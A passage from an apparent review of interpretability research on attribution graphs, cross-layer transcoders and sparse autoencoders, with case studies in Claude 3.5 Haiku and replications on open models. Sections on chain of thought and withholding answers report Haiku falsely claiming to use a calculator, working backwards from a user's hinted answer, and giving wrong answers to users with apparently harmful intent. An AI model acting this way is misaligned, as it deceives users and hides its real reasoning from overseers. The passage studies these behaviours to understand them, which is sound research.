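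In the invented example, Texas supplies 4.0 of the 7.4 units of input to "say Austin", ignoring signs, or a share of 0.54. Suppose "say Austin" accounts for 0.6 of the input to the output token "Austin", and Texas also supplies 0.2 of it directly. The influence of Texas is then $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.54 = 0.52$. The error term's influence is about 0.02.

By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. They then prune the edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The results for one prompt about an acronym show how much detail each setting loses:

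| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that the graph accounts for, as opposed to input from error terms or pruned nodes.

Finally, researchers label each remaining feature by examining texts that activate it, and group features with similar roles into supernodes. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for writing the acronym.

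Grouping also helps cope with feature splitting. The team found no single feature that was active on all 12 prompts they tried that Haiku completes with "during". But the grouping is manual and partly subjective, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. A post on *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt.

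### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model say the name of a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" features. A shortcut also connects Dallas to "say Austin" without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku works out the answer in two steps but also has a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

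The attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way from Haiku. To test whether Haiku works as the graph describes, the researchers changed the features' contributions inside Haiku. They had labeled and grouped the features before seeing the results.

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made Haiku continue the sentence with something other than a capital.

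For a more specific test, the researchers made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and a shortcut from Dallas would have favoured "Austin". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

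These interventions are harder than ordinary feature steering because a CLT feature writes to many layers. A change at layer 2 can alter the MLP output at layer 3, so adding the feature's contribution at both layers could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, the researchers calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the later MLP layers respond.

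With this procedure, direct effects up to the chosen layer automatically agree with the graph, so only the later effects and the model's answer test it. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero changed too little. They suspect their features capture only part of each mechanism.

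### How closely the graphs match the model

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7%, so the Dallas graph comes from the less accurate CLT.

A CLT can have small errors overall and still miss an essential step, so the replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt rather than to an error term. On the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", a CLT scored 0.61 and per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, because completeness also counts partial explanations.

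Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs' predictions more broadly on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn in the original model and measuring how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72. This suggests the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which, though the test covers only changes spread over a few layers.

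The match was much worse over longer distances. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over the following layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed activations better, so training a bigger CLT may not make the graphs more faithful.

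The method also fails outright on some prompts. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where Haiku's refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these show only a small part of what the model does.

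### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested which features carry over when the places in a prompt change, for example from Dallas to Oakland. It reports that 64% of features transferred, mostly in early layers, and that features promoting a particular answer were more specific and appeared in later layers.

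Some weights between features are the same for every prompt, which suggests a more general map. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large weights by accident although they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active at the same time:

$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

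Here $V_{st}$ is the fixed weight and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. In May 2026, an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread used these adjusted weights to distinguish two features that both seemed to be about the word "green". One connected mainly to features for numerical colour codes and the other to features for naming colours. But the adjustment handles inhibition badly, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and the formula gives their connection a weight of zero.

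### Explaining attention

The biggest gap in the original method comes from holding attention fixed. A graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head moved it. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally", but this explains almost nothing because it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

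In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to answer such questions. An attention head scores an earlier position by combining the residual stream there, $x_k$, with the residual stream at the current position, $x_q$. If an SAE breaks both into features, the score breaks into pairs:

$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\; v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j$$

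The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head, $a$ stands for feature activations and $v$ for feature directions. The full version also includes bias and error terms. In a made-up example, if one feature has an activation of 2 at the current position, another has an activation of 3 at the earlier position, and the last part of the formula is 0.5 for that pair, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score.

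The researchers also need to know which attention heads are responsible for each edge. This is impractical with a CLT because information can pass through a series of heads between two features. If each layer has 10 heads, a signal can go through any one of them or stay in the residual stream, which gives over 160,000 possible routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that edges through the MLP layers lose the linearity that transcoders were used to provide, so explanations of those steps may hold only for the prompt being studied.

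For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. The researchers weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where these heads used them to calculate their scores. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". The researchers had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop attending.

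The researchers also used the method to explain how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph had shown only that Haiku said "B" because "B" appeared in the prompt. Some attention heads attend to positions where "correct answer" features are active, and these features were active on option B, "1945". When the researchers weakened them on option B and added them to option A or C, Haiku changed its answer to A or C respectively.

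The formula explains the score of each position separately, but positions compete for a head's attention. A head may attend to one position mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

### Open tools and an independent test

Anthropic released a library for making attribution graphs on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed it (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Decode Research built a version for Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and share graphs without writing code.

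The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) calculates the edges of the attribution graph for a given prompt, prunes the graph, displays it for labelling and lets the user change features. It works with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders and supports models with up to 14 billion parameters. The smallest setup runs on a free Google service because the library keeps most of the transcoders' weights on disk until it needs them.

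The team used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and again found Texas features. Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. When the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303 and "Austin" fell to 0.087. The result shows that the two-step mechanism isn't unique to Claude, although such large multiples take the features well outside their usual range.

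A stricter test applies the method to a mechanism researchers already know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and others had already found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 were active per token. The CLT reached 59% token accuracy. The researchers found features in the graph that promoted larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. They also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

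But the features only partly matched the known mechanism. The feature with the largest effect on "18" promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, and some features worked only for a narrow range of years. Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, which may have included irrelevant ones, and measured each feature's effect in isolation. The study therefore supports using CLTs to find relevant features quickly, but not relying on them to recover the whole mechanism.

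### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A CLT is trained only to reproduce MLP outputs, so it may compute them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this from the start. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other, but the CLT's graph did not show this. Anthropic's researchers later described, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a toy model in which an ordinary transcoder trained to imitate a network that computes absolute values can use a different mechanism.

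In February 2026, Georg Lange and colleagues argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, that the problem is systematic because the training loss rewards CLTs for skipping intermediate steps. The programme of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, includes a paper with the same title.

Their main demonstration is a two-layer network built by hand. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

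$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, then $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum inside the last ReLU is 0, and so is $i$.

Both a CLT and per-layer transcoders reconstructed this network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer version used the intermediate values $e$ to $h$ to compute $i$, as the network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer, and eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table from the inputs to every output, including $i$. A researcher reading the CLT's graph would conclude that the network has one step when it has two.

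The penalty encourages the CLT to do as much as possible early on, because an active early feature can also write to later layers with little added penalty. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The joined vector has a length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The tanh widens the gap. If $c$ times the activation is 0.5, the single feature incurs a penalty of $\tanh(1.5)\lambda \approx 0.91\lambda$, and the nine features together incur $9\tanh(0.5)\lambda \approx 4.16\lambda$.

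Results from real language models fit this prediction. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers. The contribution from per-layer transcoders was spread fairly evenly across layers.

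The choice of transcoder can also change the conclusion about a prompt. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT License, a common software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs along with some memorisation, while the CLT's graph appeared to show only memorisation. Lange and colleagues found that the verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is fairly strong evidence that the CLT missed something in the model.

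It doesn't settle which graph is more accurate. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a lookup table on this prompt and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Their toy network also has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn.

Commenters on the post disagreed about what should count as unfaithful. One wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the toy network give different outputs, and cared about the mechanism only if getting it wrong leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange replied that two models could multiply any numbers correctly by different methods, so matching outputs wouldn't prove that the mechanisms match. Another commenter thought the licence example might just show that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues answered that the loss encourages CLTs to miss such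 features, and that they were working on more cases.

The objection affects some parts of a graph more than others. In the toy network, the CLT left out a real step but didn't add a false one. If that is the usual error, the Texas step in the Dallas graph is fairly reliable, especially since the swap to California confirmed it. The shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" is more doubtful, because a CLT that skipped a step would produce the same kind of edge.

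Lange and colleagues suggest limiting each feature to a few nearby layers, or basing the penalty on the sum of its decoder vectors' individual lengths, so that a feature writing to nine layers is penalized as much as nine features. They hadn't tested either remedy. A commenter who had tried the second on CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

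## What circuit tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025)

The Dallas prompt is the introductory example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model". Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, adds numbers and refuses requests, among other tasks. They present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, not as a survey of how it works. They call the cases a biased sample, because they come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked. Each graph also covers only one prompt. They tried to choose the cases before running the interventions, which makes the interventions a fairer test than the graphs alone.

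Like the Dallas prompt, one medical case depends on a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and Haiku has to suggest one other symptom to ask about. It answers "visual disturbances". In the graph, her symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activate features for its other symptoms. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disorders, which the original graph included as an alternative diagnosis.

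### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of whether Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming verse. Haiku writes one token at a time, so it could write most of a line before looking for a rhyme. The researchers expected this and set out to show that it didn't plan ahead. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

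The graph for the word "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features on "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for rhyming with that sound. The rhyming features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to features that made Haiku write "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

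Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made Haiku write a line ending in "habit". Adding a "green" feature, which the researchers had found in another poem, produced a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at each token position in turn, the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

To see whether the planned word also affected the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for the word "like" in the middle of it. The same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line to suit "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku normally wrote about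 the peaceful night, but with the "green" feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This is good evidence that a feature at the newline can make Haiku write towards a particular word. It is less clear how often Haiku does so without intervention. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, their dictionary may have missed these features, or Haiku may not have planned.

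### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and made Haiku answer in that language.

The researchers then replaced each part in turn. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. This worked only when the synonym features were about four times as active as normal. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot". Both sets of replacement features came from English prompts, but they worked in all three languages. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

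The circuits overlap a lot but aren't identical. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, and 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. English also has a special role, because the shared features for largeness often promote the English words more strongly than the French or Chinese ones. The graphs omit one important step, because the features for opposites seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, and the method holds attention fixed.

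For a broader test, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the overlap increases with the length of the text. Longer texts might simply activate more features by accident, so the researchers compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first ones. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and that much of this representation doesn't depend on the language.

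### Two paths for one sum

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku computes the answer along two paths at once. One path approximates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

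When a user asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. But the graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a separate way.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

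The interventions show that these features influence the answer, but Haiku may not store its sums as a table of digit pairs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues discussed this problem in an August 2025 post on Neuronpedia by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Training a transcoder doesn't preserve such shapes, so the transcoder may break one helix into many features that look like entries in a table. A graph of one sum also can't show how the model adds numbers in general.

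### Declining to answer by default

There is no well-known athlete called Michael Batkin. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any conversation, it completed the sentence with a made-up answer, "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant directly activate this group, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

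Turning up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty, with replies such as "Hypothetical". Other results fit the explanation less well. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations.

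This circuit can fail without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. In the Karpathy case, several "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Haiku recognised the name. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, Haiku eventually declined to answer.

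So the circuit seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which isn't the same as knowing the fact the user wants. This could explain other invented answers about well-known people, but the researchers traced only this one natural example in detail.

Haiku can also say it doesn't know the answer to a question that it can answer correctly. In an example Anthropic described in August 2025, Haiku's instructions said that it was a preschool student, and the user asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without those instructions, it answered correctly. In the graph, features for preschool children led to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened features for saying "I don't know".

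### Reasoning that doesn't match the computation

Language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, a practice called chain of thought. The written steps may differ from the computation that produces the answer, as in Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems to see whether graphs could reveal such differences.

In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed it computing this step.

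The second problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it had no access to. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and Haiku appeared to be guessing.

The third problem used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, which Haiku then presented as the cosine. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 is close enough that a reader couldn't tell from the number alone that Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer.

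Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the number the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new number. On the square root problem, Haiku always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

The evidence that Haiku worked backwards is stronger than the evidence that it guessed. Several features and two kinds of test support the conclusion that it worked backwards. The conclusion that it guessed depends on finding no calculation in an incomplete graph, and Lindsey and colleagues accept that Haiku might have done some computation they couldn't see. They also call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find, so the example doesn't show that graphs would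 reveal false reasoning in an ordinary conversation. They couldn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because that depends on attention.

### From specific harms to a general refusal

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. The request doesn't mention the danger, so Haiku has to infer it. Its refusals usually begin "I apologize", and the researchers traced the decision to refuse back from the word "I".

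Lindsey and colleagues checked whether other refusals work the same way, using adjusted weights that describe connections between features across prompts, together with graphs for 200 varied harmful requests. They found two connected kinds of features. Some respond to a particular harm, such as backdoors in software, and are active mostly in text like that used in pretraining. These specific features feed into features for harmful requests in general, which are active mostly when a user asks the assistant for something inappropriate. The general features then activate features for refusing.

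The researchers propose that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that finetuning connects them to a general "harmful request" feature that leads to refusal. Their main evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. But that text contains few refusals by an assistant, so the dictionaries might lack these features even if the model had them. Comparing the same model before and after finetuning would be a better test.

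Several dozen features consistently influenced Haiku's refusals. They formed several loose groups with different meanings, so refusal seems more complicated than a single yes-or-no direction.

### Withholding the right answer

Haiku sometimes gives a wrong answer instead of refusing when a user seems to have a harmful purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic published a preliminary study of this behaviour using 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers began each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

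The researchers used a "correct answer" feature to test whether the sentence had its effect by changing which option Haiku represented as correct. The feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases.

The attention heads that normally select the answer also no longer reliably attended to the right option, so Haiku was not selecting that option and then reversing the choice in a later step.

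Normally, as in the Second World War question, the "correct answer" feature raises these heads' scores for the right option. But when the purpose is harmful, a feature that is active when the assistant declines a request and offers an alternative combines with features for harmful phrases to lower that score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. As a result, the two options received similar attention, and the wrong one often received more.

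An accuracy of 48.1% is close to chance on two-option questions. If Haiku had been deliberately choosing the wrong option, its accuracy should have been much lower. The result therefore looks more like something interfered with how Haiku selects an answer than like deliberate deception, though deceiving on only some questions could produce a similar average.

The base model, which has had only pretraining, answered every question correctly even with the harmful purpose included. The behaviour therefore emerges after pretraining, but the researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They also found that parts of the activations that their dictionary couldn't explain interact with the same refusal feature. Haiku seems to use a similar mechanism when users list medical symptoms and it tells them to see a doctor instead of diagnosing them.

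### Looking for the same mechanisms in other models

Lindsey and colleagues write in the joint Neuronpedia post that researchers who applied the method to small open models reproduced many of the original findings, including the two-step Dallas answer in Gemma 2 2B. But small models do fewer interesting things, and error terms often prevented the researchers from tracing important circuits.

The planning result has had the most scrutiny, and the evidence from other models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE feature in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that responds to words rhyming with "light". It is also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, where the model could plan the next rhyme, but not on the newline after the second. A similar feature in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is not active on the first of these newlines, and steering at that position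 doesn't change Llama's rhymes.

A model can represent a rhyme in advance without writing words that lead up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore call something planning only if an internal representation both causes the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and makes it write words that lead up to that word (backward planning). Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the study in its fellowship programme, so this isn't a wholly independent test.

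One study tested five of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In one simple task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which requires anticipating "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Its features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching off such features made it worse at choosing "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had features of the same kind, and strengthening these features often corrected the models' mistakes.

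On couplets, the larger models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from these new lines and from the original ones, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the new lines hadn't made the rhyme easier to reach. Haiku, by contrast, had changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".

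*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found even less planning in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, steering at the newline made the chosen word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme at the end. The Anthropic team traced features back from a completed rhyme, but Jacopin chose them by the words they promote, so he could have missed a plan that other features represented.

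He therefore ran another test on the same model without using features. He took two poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied the residual stream in every layer at the following newline from one poem to the other. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't use the newline to plan its rhymes.

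Planning may require a larger model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word and found that information about it at the newline emerges as Qwen, Gemma and Llama models get larger. However, a probe can't show that a model uses this information. Jacopin also treats his result as a limit on where planning occurs, not a refutation of the Haiku study. No outside group has repeated the Haiku experiment, because the model and its cross-layer transcoder are proprietary.

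## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods (2025 to 2026)

Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, which is worthwhile only if the SAE does something that simpler methods can't. The early evidence was thin. Templeton and colleagues had compared SAE features with steering vectors on only seven concepts, all ones where the features had already worked. In 2025, other groups ran larger comparisons on open models, and SAEs did worse in most of them.

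### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning and several supervised methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models. The researchers tested two layers in each model and took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. The supervised methods learned each concept from up to 144 short examples, half of which contained it. The SAE needed no examples because the researchers used the feature whose label named the concept.

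In the steering test, the model answered 10 ordinary instructions per concept. An AI judge marked each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that describes the Golden Gate Bridge in fluent English but ignores the user's question scores 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to pick the best one for each concept, and tested it on the other five.

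In the detection test, each method scored passages for the presence of the concept. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than a passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
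| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which trains a single direction to both detect and steer.

Prompting steered best, mainly because of its large lead on the bigger model. The SAE features did badly, but so did almost every other method that adds a single direction. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE features. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that the direction that best separates examples isn't the best one for changing a model's answers.

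The SAE's detection score depended heavily on the labels. When the researchers used training examples instead of the labels to choose each concept's feature, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. For many concepts, the dictionary contained a useful feature under another label. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, and a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, detected the concepts about as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automated labels often describe particular words rather than abstract ideas, and that this is partly why the SAEs did poorly.

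### Probing with SAE features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. There was good reason to expect they would, because if a few features carry the concept, a probe limited to those features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. This should help most when data are scarce or faulty.

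They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard kinds trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

With so many SAE probes, one could do best on a test set by luck. The researchers therefore imitated a practitioner, who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than with the baselines alone.

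They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, SAE probes gave no advantage in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, one of the simplest baselines.

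One of these eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The features most associated with it included one for living rooms and one for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living room feature raised the AUROC on the changed examples by 0.024, so irrelevant features explain some of the failure on this task. The researchers also used the labels on SAE features to find faulty data, but they got similar results without an SAE.

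Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran its own test, on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team had expected a probe with a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text. This was mostly wrong, according to Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. A partial exception mentioned in the post is a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not on English-only data. The two sets of probing results aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

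### Features that depend on the dictionary

These results could simply mean that the SAEs were poorly trained. But some of their faults seem to come from the training objective itself.

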